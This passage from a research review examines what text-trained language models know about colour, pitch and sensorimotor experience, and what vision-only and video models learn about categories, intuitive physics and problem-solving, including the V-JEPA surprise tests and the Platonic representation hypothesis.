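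These controls make a lookup table unlikely, but the models may still have relied on what people have written about perception. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain its ratings, it mentioned the octave in 10 of the 13 cases where one frequency was double the other. A person deaf from birth who had read a textbook on acoustics could do the same. If Levine is right that language models copy what people have worked out, the models' knowledge of pitch may come partly from music theory and not just from how people describe what they hear.

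In a second experiment, people and models named 330 colours in English or Russian, choosing from 15 names for each colour. Russian has separate everyday words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboy*). GPT-4 made this distinction in Russian but drew the line in a different place. *Siniy* was its main choice for 18 colours and *goluboy* for 33, compared with 29 and 26 for Russian speakers. In English, it overused "turquoise", which was its main choice for 46 colours, compared with 15 for people. GPT-4 also named colours less well when given a less common type of colour code, although its similarity ratings held up. It may have learned some of the names from web pages that print colour codes next to names.

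### What people born blind know about colour

People blind from birth also learn about colour mainly from what others say. In 2019, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared what blind and sighted adults knew about the appearance of animals. The two groups disagreed most about colour, which is the easiest part of an animal's appearance to put into words. If the blind participants had mostly memorised descriptions such as "flamingos are pink", colour should have been among the features they knew best. Their answers suggested they often inferred an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. For example, a bat is a mammal, so it probably has fur, and it flies, so it is probably shaped like a bird.

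Molly Lewis and colleagues replied that patterns of word use also carry information about how animals look. A blind person might pick this up from hearing which words go together, without being told the facts or working them out. That would be closer to how a language model learns.

In a 2021 study, Kim and colleagues found that blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow, but understood about equally well why things have the colours they do. Both groups expected two bananas or two stop signs to share a colour, but not two cars. They also made similar predictions about objects they had never heard of. The blind participants had apparently learned more from conversation about how colour works than about the colours of particular things.

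A language model has had far more chances than a blind person to pick up particular facts about colour. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a person would take about 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. So GPT-4's good colour ratings don't show that it learned about colour the way a blind person does.

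The comparison is also limited because, as Xu and colleagues point out, blind people still have touch and internal sensations, which bear on what things look like. They can learn what a cat's fur is like by stroking it, without a description. The evidence from blind people therefore shows that a learner can do without sight if it has other senses and people to talk to, but not that words alone would be enough.

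### Rating words by sense and body part

Xu and colleagues tested how much can be learned from words alone about many features besides colour. They compared people's ratings of words with ratings from four models. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were pretrained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also pretrained on images.

The human ratings came from two existing collections. The Glasgow norms include seven features that don't refer to a particular sense or movement, such as how positive a word is (valence), how exciting (arousal), and how easy to picture (imageability). For the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experienced what a word refers to through each of six senses, including sensation inside the body, and through actions of five body parts, such as the hands or mouth. A rater might give "flower" a high score for smell and a low one for the torso. The models rated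 the 4,442 words that appear in both collections, following almost the same instructions as the people did.

The instructions differed because the models, when asked how much they experienced something by smelling it, kept answering that they had no body. Xu and colleagues instead asked how much humans experienced it that way. The study therefore measures what models can report about human experience, which they might be expected to learn from text.

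The table gives Spearman correlations for the two OpenAI models. A score of 1 means the model ranked the words in the same order as people, and 0 means the rankings were unrelated. Most of the figures come from *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study.

| Feature | GPT-3.5 (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) |
|---|---|---|
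| Median, 7 non-sensorimotor features | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Median, 11 sensory and motor features | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Valence | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Concreteness | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Imageability | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experienced by sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Experienced through the feet and legs | 0.38 | 0.58 |

People also disagree with each other, so the researchers tested whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed among themselves. They found no evidence of a shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons for non-sensorimotor features, 4 of 24 for sensory features, and 2 of 20 for motor features. All six of those sensory and motor comparisons involved GPT-4, so neither text-only model reached the human level on any sensory or motor feature.

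The gap was clearest for movement. Xu and colleagues also compared how people and models arranged words by overall similarity. For the OpenAI models, the match with people was only slightly worse for the senses than for the non-sensorimotor features, but much worse for movements. For the Google models, it was much worse for both. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models do worse on movement because people rarely write about the movements they make, or because motor knowledge depends on having a body, but their data can't show which explanation is right.

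However, a low correlation doesn't prove that a model lacks the information. GPT-3.5's 0.26 for imageability is odd, because the model scored 0.71 for concreteness, and words for concrete things are generally easy to picture. The model may have contained more information about imageability than its answers showed.

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of this in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*. They tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text. Its ratings of how much people experience things by sight were no better than guesses, with a correlation of −0.08 with human ratings. After the researchers fine-tuned it on human ratings of 2,358 words, its correlations on a separate set rose above 0.8 for seven of the eleven sensory and motor features. Ratings of a couple of thousand words couldn't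 have taught the model what hundreds of other things look and feel like, so it probably had much of the information already and learned how to express it on the rating scale.

Training the model only on Dutch sensory ratings also improved its movement ratings for English words, which fits this explanation. But training it to answer questions about sensory features, instead of giving ratings, helped very little. Wu and colleagues describe the improvement as a reorganisation of the model's representations, and their results don't rule that out.

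It's also unclear how much training on images helped GPT-4. Xu and colleagues found that its advantage over GPT-3.5 was largest for features that people associate with sight, and that this association explained about 70% of the variation in the advantage. For Gemini and PaLM, it explained 26%. But GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in many ways besides training on images. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved on the earlier models by about as much for pitch as for colour, although people don't learn about pitch from pictures. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a newer text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4.

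In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how much sensory experience is already part of language. If a great deal of it is, a text-only model has second-hand sensory information, and adding pictures should help most where writers have left out sensory details.

### Newer models and the difference between knowing and using

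*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. In one experiment, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, such as colour, touch, taste and smell, movement, and emotion. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of about 0.76 with people's ratings, while the researchers estimated that the ratings of two groups of people would correlate at about 0.89. Larger models did better. Many of these models have trained on images, so the result is little evidence of what models can learn from text alone, but it shows that the gap in ratings has become fairly small.

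The gap was much wider when the models had to produce their own answers. Chlapanis and colleagues gave them 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties, situations or associations for each. They sorted the answers into sensory and motor experience, inner states and emotions, social content, and word associations, then compared the proportions for each word with those in people's answers. No model's average correlation with people exceeded 0.37, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.97. In a second experiment with different words and categories, the highest correlation was 0.33, against a ceiling of 0.91. Larger models did no better here.

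In the first experiment, the models produced too many word associations and too few emotions and inner states. Yet valence, or how pleasant a word is, was one of the features on which the older models had matched people best. So a model can judge a word's valence but seldom mention feelings unless asked. The tests are imperfect, because the human answers in the first experiment were to German words, which the models received in English translation, and a chatbot's fine-tuning may discourage it from associating "theory" with boredom. Still, the difference between the two kinds of task is large, and it resembles the problem with probes, since a model can have information that it doesn't normally use.

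Chlapanis and colleagues also examined Google's Gemma models with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations as a small number of active features. Some features tracked human ratings of sensory and social content. When the researchers strengthened one of these features, the model gave more answers of the matching kind. This is stronger evidence than a probe could give, because it shows that the features can affect what the model writes, though not how much they affect its ordinary answers.

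### What reading contributes to seeing

If a language model learns something about the visible world from text, it should find it easier to learn to see. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning to See Before Seeing*. They trained language models of five sizes, from 340 million to 13 billion parameters, from scratch on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They then attached a ready-made vision encoder to each model and trained the combination on captioned images and visual instructions. Because they varied the text but kept the visual training the same, differences in scores on 16 visual benchmarks should come from the text.

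More text and larger models generally gave better results, but the gains varied by task. Reading words and charts in images depended more on model size than on the amount of text. To find out which text mattered, Han and colleagues trained 16 models with 3 billion parameters, each on 30 billion tokens from a single source. On a group of tasks that included counting objects and judging spatial relations, the best models were trained on code, mathematics, academic papers, or writing about art or food.

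The result for art and food is easy to understand, since writing about them is full of colours and shapes. The result for code is more surprising, because the researchers classified under 4% of the code as describing anything visual, compared with about a third of the literature.

The researchers then varied the proportions of two kinds of text. Adding reasoning text, mostly code, mathematics and science, kept improving the visual scores until it made up about 75% of the total. A small amount of text describing how things look was important, but adding more soon stopped helping. The best blend contained about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description.

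That recipe is approximate, because the average scores across all the blends ranged only from 30.7 to 32.7 and the researchers used a single random seed, so some of the differences may be chance. They also trained two larger models, each with 7 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. The model trained on a mixture with more reasoning text scored 38.6 on the visual tests, while the model trained on a mixture chosen for its language performance scored 37.3.

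| Visual tasks | Mixture chosen for language | Mixture with more reasoning text | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions about images | 46.92 | 49.59 | 2.67 |
| Reading text and charts | 21.49 | 23.63 | 2.14 |
| Science and mathematics questions | 28.35 | 29.02 | 0.67 |
| Counting, spatial and similar tasks | 46.31 | 46.59 | 0.28 |

The smaller experiments suggested that reasoning text would help most with the last two groups, which Han and colleagues treat as the ones that need reasoning. But those two groups gained least in the larger models. The larger test is therefore better evidence that the mixture works than for the explanation of why it works.

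Han and colleagues argue that code and mathematics give a model a general ability to reason, which carries over to pictures, and that varied web text separately helps with perception, most noticeably when the model has to spot small objects. Across 105 models, scores on the two perceptual groups of tasks tended to rise together, as did scores on the two reasoning groups, but the correlations were only 0.37 and 0.33.

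A test with other encoders gives better support for the first kind. The default encoder had learned from captions, so it could have supplied human categories itself. When the researchers replaced it with DINOv2 or another encoder trained without captions, more reasoning text still improved performance on reasoning tasks, while the results for perception varied from one encoder to another. Performance on perception tasks also fell most when the researchers removed the visual training examples meant to teach perception. These results fit well with LeCun's view that text is a poor source of perceptual detail. They also fit Levine's view that text passes on the results of human thinking, if the ability to reason is one of those results.

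Better reasoning doesn't always mean better visual perception. Han and colleagues note that models can answer some visual questions by exploiting the wording, and a model that reasons well may just guess better. When the researchers asked models to explain their answers, another language model judged only 4.5% of the explanations logically sound for a model trained without code reasoning, and only 9.5% for one trained only on code reasoning.

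All of these tests used still images. Han and colleagues suggest that stories may teach a model more than code does about how events unfold, which would matter for understanding video, but they haven't tested this.

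## What models learn from images and video without language

Language models learn something about the visible world from text. Researchers have also tried the opposite, training networks on images or video without text and testing whether they sort things into categories, form expectations about how objects move, and solve problems. The evidence is strongest for categories and weakest for problem-solving. Language is hard to exclude completely, because it can enter through captions, the choice of training images, or the test.

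### Categories without captions

Networks trained with captions, such as CLIP, used to do much better than vision-only networks on questions about images. One explanation was that captions teach a network which distinctions people care about. But the two kinds of network had usually learned from different images. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) removed this difference by training both kinds, with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, on the same 2 billion web images. CLIP received the images with their captions, while the vision-only networks, which used DINOv2's method, received only the images. The researchers then froze each network, attached it to the same language model, and averaged its scores on 16 sets of questions.

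CLIP was better at the smaller sizes but largely stopped improving at about 3 billion parameters. The vision-only networks kept improving, and from 5 billion parameters they could beat CLIP's average. After longer training, the largest vision-only network averaged 55.2, slightly above the 54.8 of a published CLIP model that had processed more images.

These tests measure what information the vision network passes on to the language model. ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people sorted into 1,000 categories, allows a more direct test. A linear classifier on the vision-only network's frozen output put 86.5% of the test pictures in the right category, against 86.4% for the published CLIP model. The network had therefore separated cups from vases well enough for a very simple classifier to tell them apart. But, as with any probe, people chose the categories, and the network's output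 may separate white objects from blue ones just as strongly. The network also doesn't link these groups to words, so without further training it can't compare a picture with the caption "a cup", as CLIP can.

At first, reading was an exception to the good results. A vision-only network with 2 billion parameters did much worse than CLIP on questions about charts, documents and other writing. Fan and colleagues suspected that it needed more training on images containing writing. They used a vision–language model to select two sets of images from the collection, one with any writing (about half the collection) and one with charts, tables or documents (1.3%). They retrained the network on each set, repeating images so that it always processed 2 billion in total, which meant using each image in the smaller set about 77 times.

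| Training images | Writing and charts | General questions | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP: all images, with captions | 36.1 | 72.2 | 53.0 |
| Vision-only: all images | 26.8 | 72.8 | 50.8 |
| Vision-only: images with any writing | 33.2 | 73.0 | 53.4 |
| Vision-only: charts, tables and documents | 40.4 | 70.7 | 53.7 |

A network trained without captions can learn to preserve the shapes of letters and words better than CLIP does. This doesn't show that the network can read, since the attached language model already knew what the words meant. Images that contain text also make vision-only training harder to separate from training on text, because filling in hidden parts of a photographed page is a little like predicting missing words. Fan and colleagues also trained masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden patches, and these did better on writing and charts than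 the DINOv2-style networks at every size they compared.

The pictures in the collection were also selected by their captions, which had to match a long list of terms from sources such as Wikipedia and the dictionary database WordNet. The vision-only networks never received those captions, but they learned from pictures of things that people had thought worth naming.

### Which categories captions help with

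Captions seem to help video models more with some categories than with others. *InternVideo-Next*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, compares V-JEPA 2 with InternVideo2, a model of similar size trained on captioned video. On the motion categories of Something-Something v2, V-JEPA 2 scored 72.0% and InternVideo2 scored 65.9%. On Kinetics-400, which covers human activities such as playing basketball, InternVideo2 scored higher, at 86.0% to V-JEPA 2's 83.3%. Many of those activities are recognisable from a single frame and easy to name in a caption.

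The researchers' own model beat both, with 73.0% and 88.4%, and they list it among models trained on video alone. But SigLIP, a model trained on captions, guided the first stage of its training, and part of the network started with weights from a text model. In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced SigLIP with DINOv2 in that stage. Accuracy on Kinetics fell from 75.8% to 69.3%, but a score for judging depth fell only from 59.4 to 58.3. Caption training apparently helped the model sort activities the way people do but did little to help it judge depth.

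These models all learned from far more varied pictures than any person sees. In a 2023 preprint, Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake tested what a network could learn from one child's view of the world. They used SAYCam, a collection of video from three children who wore a head camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. One child's recordings come to about 194 hours. The networks received the frames without labels or speech. The best of them reached about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet, and it separated broad categories of things. Generative networks trained on the same video could fill in the rough outline and colour of a partly hidden object but struggled with finer detail. Results for the other two children were similar.

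This is good evidence that models can learn rough visual categories without language or a web-sized dataset. But the child had already selected some of what the model saw, because a head camera mostly records whatever the child has turned towards or picked up. Levine's example of raw video, by contrast, was a camera pointed out of a window.

### How researchers measure surprise

A network can recognise a cup without expecting it to stay where it is when a curtain hides it. Developmental psychologists study such expectations in infants with the violation-of-expectation test. An infant watches two scenes that differ in one event. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out on the other side in one scene but never reappears in the other. If infants look longer at the impossible scene, psychologists take this as a sign that it violated an expectation.

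Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this test on V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. V-JEPA learned by latent prediction, with no text. The study, which LeCun co-authored, tests his claim that watching can teach a machine basic physics.

Prediction error takes the place of looking time. The encoder $f$ receives $C$ frames of a video $V$, starting at frame $t$. The predictor $p$ estimates the representation of the next $M$ frames, and a second encoder $g$ computes the representation of what actually happens in them. The surprise at that point is the difference:

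$$S_t = \lVert p(f(V_{t:t+C})) - g(V_{t:t+C+M}) \rVert_1$$

The prediction error is V-JEPA's training loss with the hidden part moved to the end of the clip. The researchers moved the window forward two frames at a time and averaged the errors over each video. The model got a pair of possible and impossible videos right if the impossible one had the higher average error, so guessing would score 50%. They didn't train the model on any of the test videos.

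Only a tiny part of this "surprise" comes from the broken law, and the rest comes from whatever else is hard to predict. In tests of object permanence, possible videos had an average error of about 0.56, and making the event impossible added about 0.008. The method still works because the two videos in a pair are nearly identical, so the other errors mostly cancel out when the two are compared.

V-JEPA is much less accurate when it judges a single video than when it compares a pair. On the private test set of IntPhys, a collection of simple simulated scenes, the largest V-JEPA made errors on fewer than 1% of pairs. When the researchers instead ranked single videos by their highest prediction error, the model's error rate was between 19% and 30%, depending on the property tested. People recruited online did somewhat worse, at 24% to 38%.

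### V-JEPA's scores by property

On the public videos, V-JEPA chose correctly in 98% of pairs from IntPhys, 66% from GRASP and 62% from InfLevel-lab. IntPhys and GRASP use simulated videos, while InfLevel-lab uses real footage. The next table breaks down the results for a smaller version of V-JEPA, with figures for untrained networks of the same design in brackets. Some untrained networks score above 50% because the paired videos differ in ways unrelated to physics.

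| Property | IntPhys | GRASP | InfLevel-lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence: hidden objects still exist | 85.7 (51.4) | 70.7 (54.1) | 72.1 (52.5) |
| Continuity: objects don't jump between places | 86.3 (51.2) | 65.0 (55.0) | – |
| Shape constancy: objects keep their shape | 83.7 (51.7) | – | – |
| Support: unsupported objects fall off platforms | – | 98.1 (58.4) | – |
| Gravity: dropped objects fall | – | 74.9 (55.3) | No clear gain |
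| Inertia: objects don't change direction unaided | – | 62.0 (54.3) | – |
| Colour constancy: objects keep their colour | – | No clear gain | – |
| Solidity: objects don't pass through each other | – | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| Collision: a struck object moves | – | No clear gain | – |

V-JEPA did best when the violation involved one object and worst when it depended on how two objects interacted. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions may be rare in the training video, or that a learner may have to handle objects itself to learn how they interact. V-JEPA failed on InfLevel-lab because its memory was too short. Those tests depend on information from an earlier clip, such as whether a cup has a bottom.

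The researchers compared V-JEPA with VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and with two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The three comparison models performed close to the level of untrained networks on most properties. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) reports overall IntPhys scores of 59.4% for VideoMAEv2 and 55.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The comparison with the language models is loose because the researchers couldn't compute a prediction error for them. Instead, they asked the models in words which video was impossible, and marked Gemini wrong when it answered that both were plausible.

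Bordes and colleagues later tested Cosmos, an Nvidia video predictor that works on an autoencoder's latents. It scored 85.4% on IntPhys, close to V-JEPA 2's 87.2%, although LeCun's argument implies that it should waste much of its capacity on visible detail. VideoMAEv2's poor result is therefore weak evidence against pixel prediction in general.

After training on only 128 hours of online tutorials, V-JEPA got over 70% of pairs right for every IntPhys property. The kind of video mattered more than the amount. Tutorials gave the best results of the three sources the researchers tried, even though V-JEPA never received their narration. Training only on Something-Something v2, a collection of short clips of people moving objects, gave almost chance-level results, although the collection was designed to teach models about motion.

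The 66% on GRASP may be inflated, because Garrido and colleagues chose the number of context frames that gave the best score for each property. *Time-JEPA* (2026) used two context frames throughout and reports 50.7% for the original V-JEPA, which is about chance. But Garrido and colleagues found that fixing the context at two frames made only a minor difference, so much of the gap probably comes from some other difference between the tests, perhaps the version of the model.

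### More realistic scenes

IntPhys 2 has photorealistic scenes, longer periods in which objects are hidden, and cameras that sometimes move. Bordes and colleagues made the videos in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path with or without a brick obstacle. The ball should hit the obstacle and change course if it is there, and carry on otherwise. Each movement is possible in one setting and impossible in the other, so a model gets no advantage from always predicting one movement more easily.

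| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| Cosmos (4 billion parameters) | 85.4 | 49.4 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 |
| People | – | 96.4 |

In most cases, the models' scores on IntPhys 2 are the best from about a dozen settings, so even these low figures overstate their performance. The models may have lost track of hidden objects and would otherwise have applied the right physics, since they process only a few seconds at a time and the videos last about ten. Either way, V-JEPA's expectations about objects didn't carry over from simple scenes to ones that look more like its own training videos.

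Another possibility is that web video is the wrong kind of training data. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), Su, LeGris and colleagues trained V-JEPA on all 472 hours of SAYCam. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2. A version trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54%, and V-JEPA 2, trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video, scored 52% in their test. Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of visual data may not be enough, though they note that 472 hours is far less than a child sees and that the recordings leave out how the child moved. Their conclusion may be right, but every model scored close to chance, so the test can't show whether one kind of training was better than another.

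### What the error responds to

In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) give a more serious reason for caution. They simulated a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. For each setting, they made one version where the sphere stops at platform height and another where it keeps falling.

| | Sphere stops | Sphere keeps falling |
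|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible; higher error | Impossible; lower error |
| Gap | Impossible; higher error | Possible; lower error |

V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the sphere stopped, whether there was a platform to stop it or only a gap. A test with only the gap would have made the model appear to know that unsupported things fall. The platform results show that its error depended on how the sphere moved, not on whether that movement was physically possible. Hristov and colleagues chose one cut-off to separate possible from impossible clips, and it wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible ones.

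In other videos, changing the colours throughout a clip lowered the error. Repeating a single frame, so that nothing moved, usually raised it, even though a motionless clip should be very easy to predict. V-JEPA 2's training had also included about a million still images, each repeated to make a clip of this kind.

A preference for one movement doesn't explain V-JEPA's 98% on IntPhys. The IntPhys videos also come in sets of four that balance the movements, so such a preference would have produced a score near 50%. But these results fit well with V-JEPA's failures on solidity, and they make high scores on less carefully balanced tests hard to interpret. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) proposes measuring the error only in the part of the video where the violation is visible, which should remove some irrelevant differences.

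V-JEPA 2 may contain more physical information than its prediction error shows. Hristov and colleagues trained linear classifiers on its internal states to separate possible from impossible events in IntPhys 2. The classifiers were right 57.9% of the time, a real but small advantage over 49.2% for a version of VideoMAEv2 and 50.0% for simple pixel statistics. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) found that the middle layers of V-JEPA 2's encoder gave better results on a surprise test than the final layers, so the network may lose some useful information about objects before its output.

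### Physical laws beyond the training data

A physical law should also hold for speeds and sizes that a learner has never seen. In 2024, Bingyi Kang and colleagues tested this in "How Far is Video Generation from World Model", using a simple two-dimensional simulator. Balls moved at constant speed, collided, or followed curved paths under gravity. The researchers trained diffusion models on these videos without any text, then gave them the first few frames of a new video to continue. At constant speed, a ball's position is

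$$x_t = x_0 + vt$$

so a few frames are enough to work out where the ball will be in all the others.

The models' predictions were almost perfect for speeds and sizes within the range of the training data. Outside that range, the errors were about ten times as large, and neither more data nor bigger networks fixed them. Models trained only on fast balls tended to speed up slow ones. A model trained on videos of red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a blue square. Kang and colleagues concluded that the models were copying the most similar training example rather than applying a physical law, and that similarity depended more on colour than on shape.

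The models did better with new combinations of familiar objects. As the researchers increased the number of combinations in the training data from 6 to 60, the share of generated videos that people judged abnormal fell from 67% to 10%. Most everyday scenes combine familiar things moving at familiar speeds, so a model trained on enough footage could predict a falling cup well without having learned anything as general as $x_t = x_0 + vt$.

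The experiment is a slightly unfair test. If no ball in the training data exceeds a certain speed, a rule with a speed limit fits the data as well as the true law does, and nothing in the training favors the true law for being simpler. Still, the results match Levine's view, which implies that models would learn regularities such as falling but not the general laws behind them. *World Models* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that current video generators usually make objects fall but don't enforce physical laws.

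### Solving problems in pictures

The best vision-only evidence of problem-solving comes from the board game Go. In VideoWorld, a 2025 project, Zhongwei Ren and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter video generator on unlabelled videos of Go boards during play. To play a move, the system generates the next picture of the board, and software locates the new stone. The researchers estimate that it reached the level of a 5-dan professional without searching through possible moves or receiving rewards for winning. It played much better after they added a component that compressed the changes over several future frames into a short code.

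This is an impressive result for a model that never received the rules in words. It also counts against the idea that a model needs written steps to learn anything resembling planning. But video of a Go board is very different from video of the view out of a window. The board has only 361 points, every visible change is a move, and a human or computer player who already knew the game chose each move. Levine's explanation for the success of language models would therefore apply here too, because the model could copy the results of those players' thinking from the stones.

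Larger video generators solve a wider range of problems, but their training includes language. In September 2025, Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind published "Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners", based on more than 18,000 videos generated by Veo 3. The researchers gave the model a picture and a written instruction, with no extra training. It could often outline objects, complete symmetrical patterns and solve mazes. Given ten attempts at each small maze, it solved 78%, while its predecessor Veo 2 solved 14%.

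Veo 3 learned from captions written by Gemini models, and each test included a written instruction. A language model rewrites the instruction before the generator receives it, so the language model could have solved some of the problems itself. Wiedemer and colleagues checked this by giving several of the pictures to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which couldn't reliably solve the mazes and some other key tasks on its own. The video generator therefore probably did much of the solving, but this doesn't show that a generator trained without captions could do the same. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises a similar doubt about physics, since a generated apple might fall because the model has learned how apples move or because the prompt mentioned falling.

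In a more controlled comparison, Acuaviva and colleagues found that CogVideoX1.5-5B, a video generator trained on captioned video, solved about twice as many ARC-AGI puzzles as the language model Qwen3-4B. They froze both models and trained small add-on modules for each on the same examples. For the generator, they turned each puzzle into a short video that starts with the question and switches to the answer halfway through. Qwen received the same grids as lists of numbers.

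The generator also did better in four of five games, including Sudoku and Connect 4. In a task that required finding a short path between two points on a grid, it connected the points 94% of the time after 300 training examples, compared with 53% for Qwen. After 3,000 examples, the figures were 99% and 80%. Qwen was better at finding checkmate in one move, probably because its training text included a lot of chess. On one-dimensional patterns, where each row of cells determines the next, neither model was consistently better.

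That last result suggests that the format of the puzzles mattered. A cell is right next to the one above it in a picture, but a whole row away in a list of numbers, so Qwen had to learn that the two were neighbours. This is less of a problem with one-dimensional patterns. So the generator's lead may come partly from receiving the grid as an image, in addition to whatever it learned from video and captions.

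The generator's 16.75% and Qwen's 8.00% on ARC-AGI are both low by current standards. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 in its July 2026 results on this version of the puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. The comparison by Acuaviva and colleagues therefore measures how much two fairly small models, with 4 billion and 5 billion parameters, learn from a few examples, and doesn't reveal a limit on what language models can do.

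### Abstract concepts that remain untested or unshown

The table lists where language was used in each of the main models. The models with the widest range of problem-solving abilities all had some language in their training.

| Model | Studied by | Language in training |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-style networks | Fan and colleagues | None in the training signal; captions helped select the images |
| Networks trained on one child's video | Orhan and Lake | None |
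| V-JEPA | Garrido and colleagues; Su and colleagues | None |
| V-JEPA 2 | Bordes and colleagues; Hristov and colleagues | None |
| InternVideo-Next | Wang and colleagues | Guidance from SigLIP; weights from a text model |
| Diffusion models of simulated balls | Kang and colleagues | None |
| VideoWorld (Go) | Ren and colleagues | None |
| Veo 3 | Wiedemer and colleagues | Captions; a language model also rewrites prompts at test time |
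| CogVideoX1.5-5B | Acuaviva and colleagues | Captions in pretraining |

None of the vision-only results shows a concept of absence like the one in "There's no milk". The object permanence results come closest, because V-JEPA's prediction error rises when a ball fails to reappear from behind a screen. But the error also rises when the ball comes out with a different shape, so a higher error means only that the video didn't match the model's prediction. Nobody has identified a state in such a model that represents something being missing.

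There is no good evidence yet that these models learn about people's goals or beliefs either. Goals would be fairly easy to test. In the 1990s, the psychologist Amanda Woodward repeatedly showed infants a hand reaching for one of two toys, and then swapped the toys. Infants of about six months looked longer when the hand went to the old place for the new toy than when it went to the new place for the old toy, as if they expected the person to want the same thing. Researchers could make paired videos of this and compare a model's prediction errors, provided they balanced the movements as IntPhys 2 does. Beliefs would be harder to test, since the model would have to predict that somebody will look for a cup where she left it, even after the video shows somebody else moving it.

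The evidence that vision-only models learn about causes is mixed. V-JEPA's success with support suggests that it has learned which events usually follow which, but it can't yet predict collisions, one of the simplest cases of one thing making another move. The results also don't show that a vision-only model can represent two possibilities as alternatives, as in "either Picasso or Twombly", or explain in steps why a move in Go is good.

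Promises are further off, since V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time.

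## Whether text models and vision models arrive at the same concepts

Text and video record the same world, so a text-only model and a vision-only model might form similar concepts if each learns that world's structure. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks trained on different kinds of data, with different objectives, are already converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, an image that Levine and LeCun's group also use. Here, pictures and sentences are both shadows of the same events, and better models recover more of those events. If this is right, the choice between text and video affects how efficiently a model learns more than it affects what the model eventually learns.

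### One world behind pictures and sentences

Huh and colleagues support the idea with a proof about an idealised world, made up of separate events that each produce a picture and a sentence. The proof concerns networks that learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. With enough training, the similarity between such a network's vectors for observations $a$ and $b$ approaches

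$$f(a)\cdot f(b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

where $P(a,b)$ is how often the two occur together and $c$ is a constant. Suppose cups turn up in 10% of moments, saucers in 5%, and both in 2%. If they were unrelated, they would coincide in only 0.5% of moments. They coincide four times as often as that, so the logarithm is about 1.39.

The proof assumes that every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and that no two events share a picture or a sentence. Pictures of cups then occur alongside pictures of saucers exactly as often as sentences about cups occur alongside sentences about saucers. A network trained only on the pictures and another trained only on the sentences therefore learn the same similarities.

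Real pictures and sentences don't pair up like this. Huh and colleagues concede that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that a description of a solar eclipse may leave out much of what it's like to watch one. They suggest two models can converge only as far as their data contain the same information. The proof also doesn't strictly cover next-token prediction or V-JEPA's latent prediction.

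Huh and colleagues also give some less formal reasons to expect convergence. Fewer internal arrangements work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best arrangement, and training tends to favour simple solutions. In a comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks were also more like one another in how they arranged pictures than the weaker models were. Abdou's group had found that text-trained models arrange colour words in roughly the way people see the colours, and Huh and colleagues recovered much the same arrangement from how often colours appear near each other in photographs.

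### Counting shared neighbours

To compare the two kinds of model, researchers take captioned pictures, and give the pictures to the vision model and the captions to the language model. Each model turns its half of the pair into a vector. For every item $i$, the researchers list its $k$ nearest neighbours in the vision model, $V_k(i)$, and in the language model, $T_k(i)$, and count how many are on both lists. Mutual nearest-neighbour agreement is the average share over all $n$ items:

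$$A = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert V_k(i)\cap T_k(i)\rvert$$

This invented example has five items. For simplicity, each model places them on a line, so each item's "vector" is a single number.

| Item | Position, vision | Position, text | Two nearest, vision | Two nearest, text | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0 | 0 | vase, teapot | teapot, vase | 2 |
| Vase | 1 | 3 | cup, teapot | teapot, cup | 2 |
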